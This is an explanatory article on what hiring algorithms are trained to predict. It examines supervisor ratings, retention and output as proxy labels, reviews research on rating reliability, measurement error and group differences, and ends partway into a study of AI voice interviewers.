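# Job-performance measures as ground truth for hiring algorithms: validity, personality prediction and fairness

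## What hiring algorithms are trained to predict

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants for an employer. Some only apply fixed rules, such as rejecting applicants for driving jobs who have no licence. Much of the rest use machine learning. An analyst supplies records of people the employer hired earlier and their later outcomes at work, and a statistical procedure searches for patterns that link the records to the outcomes. The software then scores new applicants by how well they fit these patterns.

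Psychologists who build employment tests have argued since at least the 1940s about how to measure how well hires turned out, and most of their concerns also apply to machine learning. Employers want people who will do the job well, but hardly any employer has a direct record of how well people do it. Instead, they have ratings, sales figures and payroll dates.

### From "good employees" to a table

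Suppose a parcel company wants to hire good warehouse workers. It has records on 2,000 current and former workers who answered a questionnaire when they applied. An analyst puts the records in a table with one row per person. Most columns hold features, which are facts the company knew when the person applied, such as questionnaire answers or years of experience. The last column holds the label, which is a single outcome such as a supervisor's rating from 1 to 5. The analyst then fits a model, meaning a computer adjusts a formula until the numbers it calculates from the features are as close as possible to the labels. The analyst leaves some rows out of the fitting to test the formula on them. When a new applicant fills in the questionnaire, the formula produces a predicted rating, such as 3.9, and a recruiter phones the applicants with the highest predictions.

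The table has a column for the rating but none for whether someone is a good employee. The company then treats the rating as ground truth, the correct answer against which it judges every prediction. The rating is a proxy, meaning a measurable outcome used in place of what the company wanted to know.

Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, describe a real table of this kind from a hiring platform in Mexico. It covers 8,119 people whom three large employers hired before they began screening with the platform. Each worker used a WhatsApp chatbot to rate 42 statements about subjects such as rule-following and emotional control on a scale from 1 to 5. The label is whether the person still worked for the employer after 90 days, and about half did. The researchers had no access to the platform's own models, so they fitted new ones to the same data. Given one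 random stayer and one random leaver, those models scored the stayer higher roughly 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the firm.

They then ran 172,242 later applications through all three firms' models, which ranked them in almost unrelated orders. The rank correlations were between −0.07 and −0.11, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Models fitted to separate halves of one firm's data agreed better (0.38 to 0.45). The study did not observe any worker at two firms, so it compares the models' predictions, not how the same person fared at different firms. Still, the most likely explanation is that each model had learned to predict who stays at one particular firm. That is useful to the firm, but very different from predicting who is good at the work in general.

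The training data includes only people the company hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. This is known as the selective labels problem.

### The outcomes employers record

The choice of label usually falls to the employer. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, went through the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments in April 2019. Eight of the vendors built assessments from data on the client's own past and current employees, and vendors in general left it to clients to pick the outcome. That survey is old by the standards of the industry, but the same few outcomes keep turning up in later work:

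- An interview rating records what an interviewer thought of a candidate before the candidate had done any of the work.
- A supervisor's rating records one manager's opinion of an employee at the time of a review.
- Retention, or tenure, records whether a person was still on the payroll at some date, whatever the reason for staying or going.
- Sales or output figures record how much somebody sold or produced, including whatever the territory, the shift or the equipment contributed.
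- Promotion records a decision by managers to move somebody up, which also takes a vacancy.

Some developers do not use the records. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the employer names a group of current staff as "good". Those employees play cognitive-test games, and the developer trains a model to find applicants with similar results.

Interview ratings have another drawback as a label, because a model trained on them predicts the opinion of the people who will make the final choice anyway. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) shows mathematically that if two screening algorithms predict true quality equally well, the employer should prefer the one that agrees less with its hiring managers, because its scores add more to what the managers already know. Training on the managers' own scores instead maximizes agreement.

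### What psychologists mean by job performance

*The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) reports a consensus definition of job performance as things people do that contribute to the organisation's goals. Under this definition, a salesperson's performance consists of calling customers, listening to them and following up. The sales total is a result, which also depends on prices, territory and luck. An outcome counts as a measure of performance only if it is almost entirely under the person's control. Campbell and Wiernik also distinguish performance from attrition and promotion.

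Under this strict definition, retention and promotion don't count as job performance, and sales figures mostly don't either. An interview rating doesn't qualify because it is made before the person starts the job. Of the five measures listed above, only the supervisor's rating is meant to measure job performance.

Rotundo and Sackett (2002), in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings*, divide job performance into three broad parts. Task performance is producing a good or providing a service. Citizenship performance is behaviour that supports the social and psychological environment of the workplace, such as helping a struggling colleague. Counterproductive performance is voluntary behaviour that harms the organisation, such as theft. According to the research that Campbell and Wiernik review, citizenship and counterproductive behaviour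 have different causes and the same person can be both helpful and dishonest, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

Rotundo and Sackett asked managers in five jobs to give overall ratings to fictional employees, whose profiles described their task performance, how much they helped others, and counterproductive behaviour such as theft. They used the ratings to work out how much weight each manager gave to each of the three. One group of managers weighted task performance most heavily, another weighted counterproductive behaviour most heavily, and the rest gave large and equal weights to both. The managers' demographic characteristics did not explain the differences. Real reviews may well be messier, but if managers differ in similar ways in practice, a column of overall ratings from thirty supervisors mixes several definitions of a good worker, with no way to tell from the table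 which definition applies to which row.

### The criterion problem

Psychologists check a selection test against an outcome measure called the criterion, which plays the same role as the label in machine learning. Good criteria are hard to find, and Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, ranked this "criterion problem" among the most important and most difficult in personnel research. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of job performance measurement in the US military, draws on Thorndike's 1949 idea of the "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. This goal is an abstraction, and any measure an employer can collect only approximates it.

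A criterion can be a poor approximation of job performance in two ways. It is contaminated when it records things other than performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the American professional society for work psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making, so that the score influences the rating. A criterion is deficient when it leaves out parts of performance. The National Research Council's example is the grade from a military training course, which is based largely on written tests and may leave out equipment handling that the job requires.

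Contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor. When a supervisor has seen the test scores, for example, the test will appear to predict the supervisor's ratings well, partly because the scores influenced those ratings. The same problem arises when an employer shows managers an algorithm's scores and later uses those managers' ratings to check the algorithm.

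### Correlation, reliability and validity

The usual summary of how well a test predicts a criterion is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. At 0 the two have no linear relationship, and at 1 they rise together in a perfectly straight line. The National Research Council illustrates what lies between with hypothetical figures for 400 people:

| Job performance | Low test score | Middle test score | High test score |
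|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Above average | 11 | 24 | 30 |
| Adequate | 40 | 144 | 53 |
| Unacceptable | 47 | 16 | 2 |

The correlation here is .40, a size that the Council describes as not unusual for a selection test. Nearly half of the low scorers perform unacceptably, against 2 in 100 of the high scorers. Yet more than half of the high scorers are merely adequate, and two of the low scorers are superior. (By a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped scores, the Mexican retention models correspond to correlations of about .6 to .7. That is startlingly high for 42 agree-or-disagree statements, and a good reason to want a replication.)

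Reliability is the consistency of a measure across repeated measurements. For ratings, the kind that matters is interrater reliability, the correlation between two raters' scores of the same people. Hands-on tests can also be unreliable. In Marine Corps data that the Council reproduces, riflemen's scores on repeated testing had a reliability of .73 for land navigation but only .20 for one task with the squad automatic weapon.

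Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Criterion-related validity is expressed as a single number, the correlation between a test score and a measure of job performance. A measure can be reliable without being valid for a particular purpose. For example, retention after 90 days is a very reliable label because two clerks who check the payroll will agree almost perfectly on who was still employed, but their agreement is not evidence of how well anyone worked.

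Many of the tests in question measure personality, and the standard scheme for that is the Big Five:

- conscientiousness (being organised and persistent)
- extraversion (being outgoing and assertive)
- agreeableness (being kind and cooperative)
- emotional stability (staying calm; the reverse is neuroticism)
- openness (being curious and imaginative)

Each broad trait divides into narrower facets. Judge et al. (2013) pooled results on how 30 facets relate to job performance, from 410 samples totaling 406,029 people.

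People usually get their Big Five scores by rating statements about themselves, and an analyst can use those scores as features. Tools that infer personality from a video interview or a game are instead trained to predict the scores. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the developer of such a tool has to use another psychological test as ground truth, and that different tests of the same trait do not agree perfectly. Even accurate predictions of a test score do not establish whether the trait has much to do with the job.

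### What measurement error does to a correlation

Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(predictor reliability × criterion reliability)

Suppose a trait's true correlation with job performance is .30 and a questionnaire measures the trait perfectly. The correlation observed in a study will then be .30 times the square root of the reliability of the performance measure. Competing estimates put the reliability of supervisors' ratings at .52 and .65, which would give observed correlations of about .22 and .24.

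Researchers usually apply the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability to estimate what a perfectly reliable criterion would have shown. An observed .22 becomes .31 with the lower reliability and .27 with the higher one, so estimates of how well tests work depend on how well supervisors are thought to agree. The corrected figure is called operational validity. It may also include a correction for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when researchers can study only people the employer has already selected.

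The formula corrects only for random error. Random error in the label makes a predictor look worse than it is, but it largely averages out when the analyst fits a model to enough data, so the model may be better than its measured accuracy. Contamination may not average out, and it can push the observed correlation above the true one. If the supervisors had seen the test scores, the observed correlation would already be too high, and dividing by the square root would raise it further.

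### The label as a decision

The outcome that a machine learning model predicts is also called the target variable, and textbooks tend to treat it as given. Passi and Barocas (2019) argue in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that someone always chooses it, often for convenience. An employer who wants personable sales staff, for example, has no measure of "personable", so the model predicts sales figures instead.

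Their evidence comes from car finance, where one of them spent six months as a working data scientist inside a large American company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it wanted to improve the quality of these leads. The team decided that a good lead was one that a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. Following business wisdom, it then defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The models did little better than chance near the cut-off, and the company halted the project.

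The choice between those labels would have affected applicants' chances of a referral. Predicting dealers' decisions would have reproduced the dealers' existing preferences but left most applicants some chance. The cut-off would have excluded everyone below 500, including the kind of applicant dealers had sometimes financed before. The team never openly debated this and chose mostly on the availability and cost of data. This is one project in another industry, though Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in other projects at the company. The parcel company could easily choose its label for the same reasons if it had ratings for a third of its staff and leaving dates for all of them.

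Passi and Barocas give three reasons why the choice of label can disadvantage one group of applicants. One is that the label may correlate with group membership. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that defines good staff as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, that label disadvantages them even if they do the job better.

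The label may also be less accurate for one group than for another. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, consider this the most critical measurement error in hiring data because current biases in human ratings contribute to it. The error is hard to detect because the test data carry the same faulty labels. The accuracy figure therefore describes how well the model predicts the label, and fairness measures that rely on those labels have the same defect. Finally, the available features may predict the label better for some groups than for others.

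Gala and colleagues built a simulator to show how the definition of a "good" employee affects who is selected. The user creates two definitions by choosing how much weight to give each of five cognitive traits, and the simulator trains a model on each, using real people's test results. The two models often select starkly different shares of men and women. The data contain no job outcomes, so they cannot show which definition is better.

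Checking whether a hiring algorithm is trained to predict good work takes evidence about the labels it learns from. Studies of agreement between raters estimate the reliability of supervisors' ratings, and company records can be used to check how retention, output and promotion relate to good work. Evidence on personality comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and from a smaller body of research on real applicants, who have a reason to present themselves well. Evidence on the hiring tools comes from validation studies, often by people with a stake in the result, and from audits by outsiders who usually see only inputs and outputs. Mathematical analysis can show how a given error in the label would distort a fairness measure, but not how large the error is at any actual employer. Court cases and regulators' guidelines show what an employer has to prove when someone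 challenges a test.

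## How well supervisors' ratings measure performance

Supervisors' ratings are the only common label that employers intend as a measure of job performance. They are hard to check because nobody has a perfect record of performance to compare them with. In a laboratory, researchers can show all the raters the same videotaped worker and treat the pooled judgment of experts as the right answer. In *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016), the write-up of a debate among work psychologists and managers, the critics of ratings say that accuracy is prohibitively difficult to measure directly outside such experiments. Most of the evidence from real workplaces therefore comes from comparing supervisors with one another.

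### Two supervisors, the same workers

Studies of interrater reliability usually use workers who each have two supervisors. Suppose a day manager and an evening manager at the parcel company oversee the same 200 people. Each manager scores all 200 without consulting the other, and an analyst correlates the two sets of scores. This correlation is the interrater reliability of a single manager's rating.

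*Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled such studies and found an average correlation of .52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Researchers without their own reliability figure then used this one to correct their results. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .52 means that two supervisors will agree on which of two randomly chosen workers is better about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

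Supervisors agree with their own earlier ratings much more than they agree with each other. When the same supervisor rates the same people twice, some time apart, the two sets of ratings correlate at about .81. Carelessness and passing moods therefore can't explain most of the disagreement between supervisors. Supervisors seem to hold fairly settled opinions of their staff, and those opinions differ from one supervisor to the next.

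### Why the estimate rose from .52 to .65

The newer figure, .65, comes from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 132 samples. It raises the 67 percent above to about 73 percent. Much of the difference between the older and newer figures probably comes from how the researchers weighted the studies and which workers and raters the studies covered. Supervisors are unlikely to have simply become better at rating in the meantime.

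The 1996 analysis weighted each study by its number of workers. More than two thirds of its 14,650 workers came from a single data set, which Rothstein published in 1990, so the average was bound to be close to Rothstein's result. Zhou and colleagues used the Morris estimator, which also accounts for how much results vary from study to study. When they vary a lot, a study of 10,000 workers provides only a little more information about other workplaces than a study of a few hundred, so the estimator weights the studies more equally.

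The way studies are weighted can change their average reliability a lot. For example, if one study of 10,000 workers has a reliability of .50 and ten studies with 100 workers each have a reliability of .65, the average is .51 when studies are weighted by number of workers and .64 when they are weighted equally.

Rothstein's data were also unusual in two ways that could have lowered the figure. The people rated were themselves supervisors, and Zhou and colleagues found lower agreement about managers (.57) than about other employees (.68). The second rater was also well placed to judge but not necessarily another direct supervisor. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that pairing a direct supervisor with someone else, such as a more senior leader, understates how reliable direct supervisors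 are. They kept only studies in which both raters directly supervised the worker, which left 22 samples with an average interrater reliability of .65.

Reliability also varies with the purpose of the rating. Supervisors have little reason to shade a score given to a researcher, but several reasons to shade one that decides somebody's bonus. Speer and colleagues found a reliability of .67 for research ratings and .60 for ratings that employers collected for their own use. The gap was wider in a broader set of studies that did not require two direct supervisors, with estimates of .61 and .45, though the lower figure is based on only 18 samples. In the same broader set, supervisors who answered several questions about overall performance agreed slightly better than those who gave a single score, at least when the ratings were for research.

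A company's personnel files contain the ratings that affected people's pay, so for a label taken from old appraisals, a reliability between .45 and .60 is probably a better guess than .65. Zhou and colleagues advise against using one average for every job and recommend figures for the particular job or workplace. The parcel company may struggle to produce such figures, because it would need many workers whom two supervisors know well.

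If it does have such workers, averaging the two ratings helps. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Starting from .52, two raters give .68 and three give .76. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent of each other.

### Colleagues and the workers themselves

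Workers' own ratings are a poor substitute for a second supervisor's. Across the 115 samples in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), they correlate with supervisors' ratings at only .22, or .34 after correction for measurement error. In Western samples, people also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. (Standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and in a bell curve about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) So a vendor that checks its test against employees' ratings of their own performance learns little about how supervisors would rate them.

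*Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (Conway and Huffcutt, 1997) found a correlation of .34 between peers' and supervisors' ratings. Peers and supervisors may see different aspects of an employee's behavior, or they may be judging the same thing unreliably.

*The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence* (2002) describes an attempt to separate the two explanations by allowing for how hard each aspect of performance is to rate. After this adjustment, peers and supervisors agreed completely about overall performance, productivity, effort, job knowledge, quality and leadership, but still differed about administrative competence, interpersonal competence and acceptance of authority. The difference over acceptance of authority makes sense, since people may well behave differently when their supervisor is present.

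*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* attributes more of the variation in ratings to whether the rater is a boss, peer or subordinate than earlier studies did. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that these differences reflect alternative and perhaps equally valid perspectives, not mere bias. If so, a label based only on bosses' ratings would be deficient, because it would miss what peers and subordinates see.

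### How much of a rating is about the worker

A correlation between two raters does not show why they disagree. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used a richer design with two sets of managers (2,350 and 2,142 people). Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves on the same three.

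Each manager had several raters and each rater gave several ratings, so Scullen and colleagues could divide up the variance, or how much the ratings differ. High scores from all of a manager's raters count as an effect of the manager's performance. High scores on all three aspects from only one rater count as an effect of that rater's personal tendencies. Variance that fits no pattern counts as random error.

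| Source of variance | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

Most of the small remainder came from the raters' positions. On these figures, ratings depend more than twice as much on the rater as on the person being rated.

That implies much less agreement than an interrater reliability of .52. If two raters share only about a quarter of their variance, their ratings should correlate at about .25. Agreement was probably lower in part because the seven raters included subordinates and the managers themselves, who tend to agree less with the others. The ratings also covered separate aspects of performance, and the managers' employers had collected them for staff development. The 62 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to supervisors' overall ratings alone.

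Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues examined supervisors' ratings separately in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. In one of their two British samples, 244 supervisors rated 392 managers at a manufacturing company on four aspects of performance. The manager's general performance accounted for 29 percent of the variance in one supervisor's score for one aspect, and 50 percent when the researchers averaged scores over all the questions and about two supervisors per manager. Differences connected with the raters made up nearly all the rest.

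Managers' particular strengths and weaknesses across the four aspects explained at most about 1 percent of the variance in ratings. If an employer's supervisors resemble the ones studied, a model trained on ratings of teamwork and another trained on ratings of customer service will both mostly predict the supervisors' general impression of each person.

Jackson and colleagues also found that some supervisors gave everyone higher scores than other supervisors did. This leniency accounted for 17 to 22 percent of the variance, and it causes a problem in hiring data that would not show up in the two-manager study. If the evening manager adds a point to all 200 scores, the correlation with the day manager's scores does not change. But in a table where thirty supervisors have each rated only their own team, everyone on a lenient supervisor's team looks like a good hire.

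An analyst could subtract each supervisor's average from the ratings, but this would also erase real differences between teams. The critics in the *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* debate describe one manager who gives 4s and 5s and another who gives 2s and 3s. The first manager may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better staff, and there may be no way to tell which.

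Some of the disagreement between supervisors may reflect real differences in how well an employee does different tasks. Jackson and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who mostly sees an employee dealing with clients and another who mostly sees the same employee managing logistics, when the employee may be better at one than the other. To estimate how much of the rater variance reflects such differences, the researchers used a figure from assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates perform a series of work exercises. There, between 34 and 38 percent of the variance reflected candidates doing better in some exercises than in others.

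If the same share of supervisors' systematic disagreement were useful, simple arithmetic raises the reliability of the averaged ratings in the British sample from about .50 to about two thirds. The borrowed share is a rough guess, though, because nobody arranged for these supervisors to see their staff in set exercises. (Two of the researchers also had a financial interest in the rating systems, though they left the analysis to the others.)

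### Why two supervisors can be wrong together

Even high agreement between two supervisors would not show that their ratings are accurate, because both can make the same mistake. Supervisors talk to each other, may have read the same past appraisals, and may both like people who resemble themselves, all of which makes their ratings more alike but not more accurate.

Suppose that, at one company, 40 percent of the variance in each supervisor's ratings reflects performance, 12 percent reflects reputations that all the supervisors have heard but that are unrelated to performance, and 48 percent is specific to the individual supervisor. Two supervisors' ratings will then correlate at .40 + .12 = .52. An analyst who sees only the ratings cannot distinguish this company from one where 52 percent of the variance reflects performance.

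With enough supervisors, the 48 percent of variance specific to individual raters averages out and reliability approaches 1. But 23 percent of the variance in the averaged rating (.12 out of .52) would still come from reputation.

Correcting for unreliability doesn't remove the effect of reputation either. If a personality trait, perhaps some kind of charm, matched people's reputations perfectly but was unrelated to how well they worked, it would correlate with one supervisor's ratings at √.12, or about .35. Dividing by √.52, as the correction requires, raises this to .48. A researcher would then wrongly report that the trait strongly predicts job performance.

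### Ratings and counted output

Comparing ratings with measures that don't depend on a supervisor's judgment can reveal mistakes that supervisors share. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer et al., 1995) pooled studies that had both a rating and an objective measure, such as sales or units produced, for the same employees. The average correlation between the two was .39 after correction for measurement error. It would be close to 1 if both were good measures of the same thing.

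Supervisors' ratings can differ from a count of sales for good reasons. A supervisor may rightly allow for a salesperson's bad territory, and ratings can cover things that the count leaves out, such as helping colleagues. A supervisor who copied last quarter's sales into the appraisal form would produce a very high correlation between ratings and sales but add no information.

The .39 correlation is good evidence that an employer who swaps one label for the other will get a different model, but it does little to show which label measures performance more accurately.

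### The dispute over ratings as a criterion

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such ratings are good enough to check selection tests against. Murphy (2008), in *Explaining the Weak Relationship Between Job Performance and Ratings of Job Performance*, sorts the possible explanations for poor ratings into three models, each with a different remedy:

- In one-factor models, a rating is performance plus measurement error, and the correction for unreliability solves the problem.
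- In multifactor models, things other than performance also push ratings up or down systematically, so researchers need to isolate those influences and reduce them.
- In mediated models, supervisors distort ratings on purpose. Better forms won't help much unless supervisors also have a reason to be honest and stop suffering for it.

There are good arguments for the third model. Murphy and the other critics in the 2015 debate point out that high ratings earn staff rewards, keep relations friendly and make the supervisor's own team look successful. Few organisations reward accuracy or punish inflated scores. The critics also note that decades of work on rating forms and rater training have done little to improve ratings in actual workplaces, as one would expect if supervisors know who performs well but choose to report something else.

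Still, deliberate distortion probably can't explain most of the disagreement. When supervisors rate for research and have less reason to distort their scores, reliability rises only from .60 to .67 in the figures from Speer and colleagues. Distortion could explain more of the disagreement under the broader estimates (.45 and .61). If every supervisor inflated ratings by the same amount, the averages would be too high but the correlations would not change, so agreement studies would not detect the inflation.

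As quoted by Jackson and colleagues, LeBreton and colleagues called performance ratings "fundamentally flawed" in 2014 and treated about half of the variance as measurement error. That share is based on the old reliability estimate of .52. With .65, it would be about a third, even if every disagreement between supervisors is counted as error.

Murphy, one of the critics, has also argued, with DeShon, that supervisors may disagree because they have legitimately different views of the same worker. If so, low agreement is weaker evidence that ratings are bad. This argument is compatible with the criticism of ratings if only some of the disagreement is useful, but then .52 no longer measures how bad ratings are.

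The best-known defenders of supervisors' ratings are Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, who answered Murphy in *No new terrain* (2008). One long-standing defence, which goes back to Thorndike in 1949, is that knowing how reliable a criterion is matters more than having a highly reliable one. A noisy rating is a bad basis for one person's bonus, but a large sample of such ratings can still show which tests predict ratings. This argument holds for random error, but not for errors that supervisors share.

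Defenders also point out that separate samples from Europe produced the same figure of .52. That is decent evidence that supervisors agreed to about that extent in the studies available at the time, but it has no bearing on whether they were agreeing about performance.

Workers who get high ratings on one aspect of performance tend to get high ratings on the others. Critics often attribute this to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person colours every specific rating. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) argues that halo in individual raters does not fully explain the pattern. If it did, the link should disappear when one supervisor rates a worker's effort and another rates the same worker's quality. This argument suggests that some workers really are better at their jobs in general. However, a reputation that both supervisors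 had heard about would produce the same pattern, so the argument is weaker against bias that supervisors share than against one supervisor's private bias.

The practical argument for using ratings is that the alternatives may be worse. In the 2015 debate, the side defending ratings argued that managers will judge their staff whether or not a company records the judgments. (The organisers chose speakers to balance the two sides, so the line-up doesn't show what the profession believes.) This argument gives someone building a hiring algorithm a reason to use ratings, with care, when no better measure exists. But neither side has established how much of the agreement between supervisors reflects performance.

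### Differences between groups

Shared errors matter most for fairness when they differ by group. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) found that Black employees in the United States scored .27 of a standard deviation lower than white employees on average. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average Black employee at about the 39th percentile of white employees. The gap was larger on measures that depend heavily on cognitive ability.

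*Ethnic Group Differences in Measures of Job Performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) compared ethnic gaps in supervisors' ratings with those on objective measures, for the quality and quantity of work and for absence. The gaps on objective measures were about as large as those in ratings, or somewhat larger. If biased supervisors produced the whole gap in ratings, one might expect smaller gaps on measures that supervisors don't control.

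An earlier meta-analysis, *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, used 53 samples with both supervisors' ratings and objective measures for the same Black and white employees. This design is stronger because differences between the two kinds of measure can't come from comparing different workforces. However, some of the objective measures were cognitive tests or absence records, and cognitive tests don't directly measure how well people do their jobs.

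These results are evidence against the idea that prejudice explains the whole gap between Black and white workers' ratings. But the ratings could still be biased, because objective measures can be unfair too. Suppose Black and white workers at the parcel company are equally good, but managers more often send Black workers to the section with the heaviest parcels, which lowers their parcel counts. If the managers are also prejudiced and rate these workers lower by a similar amount, the gap in ratings will match the gap in parcel counts, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the ratings are fair.

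A gap in ratings between groups can also arise from unequal working conditions, even if the raters are unbiased. If one group had less training or worse equipment, its members may produce less, and their lower ratings could be accurate. An employer that used those ratings to judge new applicants would be treating the effects of those conditions as personal qualities.

Supervisors' ratings can be biased even when Black and white workers are rated equally on average. If a company hires Black applicants only when they are clearly better than the white applicants it accepts, its Black workers should perform better on average. Supervisors who rate the two groups the same would then be underrating the Black workers.

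Interrater reliability is almost useless for detecting a bias that supervisors share. Suppose two supervisors' ratings correlate at .60 within each of two equally large groups, and both supervisors then mark one group down by .27 of a standard deviation. The correlation across all the workers rises to about .61. A bias as large as the whole gap that McKay and McDaniel found would therefore make the ratings look slightly more reliable.

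## What company records show about retention, output and promotion

Payroll dates and sales totals have a clear advantage over supervisors' ratings because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the worker. Large employers keep these records for thousands of people, so economists can study what happens to a workforce when a company changes how it hires. Much of this evidence is about retention, partly because every employer knows when people started and left.

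### Job tests and length of stay

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied an American retail chain whose 1,363 stores introduced a personality test between June 1999 and June 2000. Before that, store managers hired using paper application forms and interviews. Afterwards, applicants also answered 100 questions on a computer, mostly about conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion, and the manager received a score coded green, yellow or red.

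Because the stores got the test at different times, the researchers could compare people who took it with people hired in the same month at stores that didn't have it yet, allowing for each store's usual turnover. Of the 33,924 people hired, 8,363 had taken the test. Testing lengthened the average stay by about 22 days, or 12 percent, in a job that half the workers left within 99 days.

Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, the working-paper version, had no data on how much each worker produced. They call length of stay "clearly an incomplete measure of productivity" but a good proxy for reliability, because unreliable people tend to quit without warning or get fired. Testing modestly reduced firings for causes such as theft and insubordination, and significantly reduced voluntary departures. These results are some evidence of better conduct at work,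 but they don't measure how fast or how well people worked.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used a similar design at 15 companies that hired about 266,000 people for one kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but it resembles data entry, test grading or call-centre work. A vendor had built the test by finding which questionnaire answers predicted success. Testing lengthened the time workers stayed in the job by just over 25 percent, or by about 14 percent counting only those who had already left. These companies had all chosen to buy the test, so others might gain less.

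Among the people in Hoffman and colleagues' data who had left, those with green scores had stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow scores, who had stayed 18 days longer than those with red ones. For about a quarter of the hires, the data also included output per hour, such as the number of calls handled, which was about the same for all three colours.

The test may still predict output despite this result. Managers hired fewer of the low scorers, and those they did hire may have impressed them in some other way.

 

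Managers at these companies could overrule the test, for example by hiring someone with a yellow score while a green applicant was available. Those who did this more often ended up with workers who left sooner. One possible defence is that they were giving up some retention to get more productive people, but the output records show no sign of that. (The data don't include job offers, so some apparent overruling may be cases where the green applicant turned the job down.)

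### What else affects how long people stay

People stay in a job when it is better than their alternatives. That depends on the local labour market, pay, shifts, commute and how their manager treats them, so Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment.

In the retail data, Black and Hispanic workers left sooner than white workers on average, but roughly 40 percent of the difference disappeared when Autor and Scarborough compared people within the same store. Minority workers more often worked in stores where turnover was high for everyone. A model trained on leaving dates from the whole chain, without adjusting for store, would attribute a store's problems to its workers.

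This also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Autor and Scarborough simulated six combinations of assumptions about bias and productivity, and only one fitted the data closely. In that one, the interviews and the test were both unbiased, and white applicants were more productive on average than Black applicants. But the simulation assumes that length of stay rises in a straight line with ability. If Black workers left sooner because they got worse shifts than white colleagues in the same store, the simulation would treat their shorter stays as a sign of lower ability. The more basic findings don't depend on that assumption. Testing lengthened stays by about 23 days for both Black and white hires and had no measurable effect on the racial mix of hires.

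Changes at work can also alter how long similar people stay. In *Generative AI at work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents whose employer began giving them an AI assistant in late 2020. Output per hour rose, and newer agents became less likely to quit. A retention model trained on records from before the change would reflect who stayed when the job was harder.

### When retention is a sensible goal

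Retention is a bad measure of performance, but an employer may reasonably want to predict it for its own sake. In the companies that Hoffman and colleagues studied, new hires spent their first weeks in paid training, yet the median worker stayed 99 days and one in six left after only a month.

If training takes three weeks, a worker who stays 99 days spends about 21 percent of that time in training. If the worker stays 25 percent longer, the share falls to 17 percent, and the company has to find and train fewer replacements. For a job like this, where output is similar across workers or hard to improve by selection, retention may well be the most useful label.

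The case is much weaker for jobs where a good worker produces several times as much as a poor one, or where the best people get outside offers. In those jobs, a retention model could cut turnover by favouring applicants who are unlikely to get better offers. An employer could also reduce turnover by improving shifts or pay, but a model that only scores applicants does not evaluate those options.

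### The experiment with AI interviewers

The largest recent experiment on hiring also relies heavily on retention. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

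| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Started and stayed at least a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
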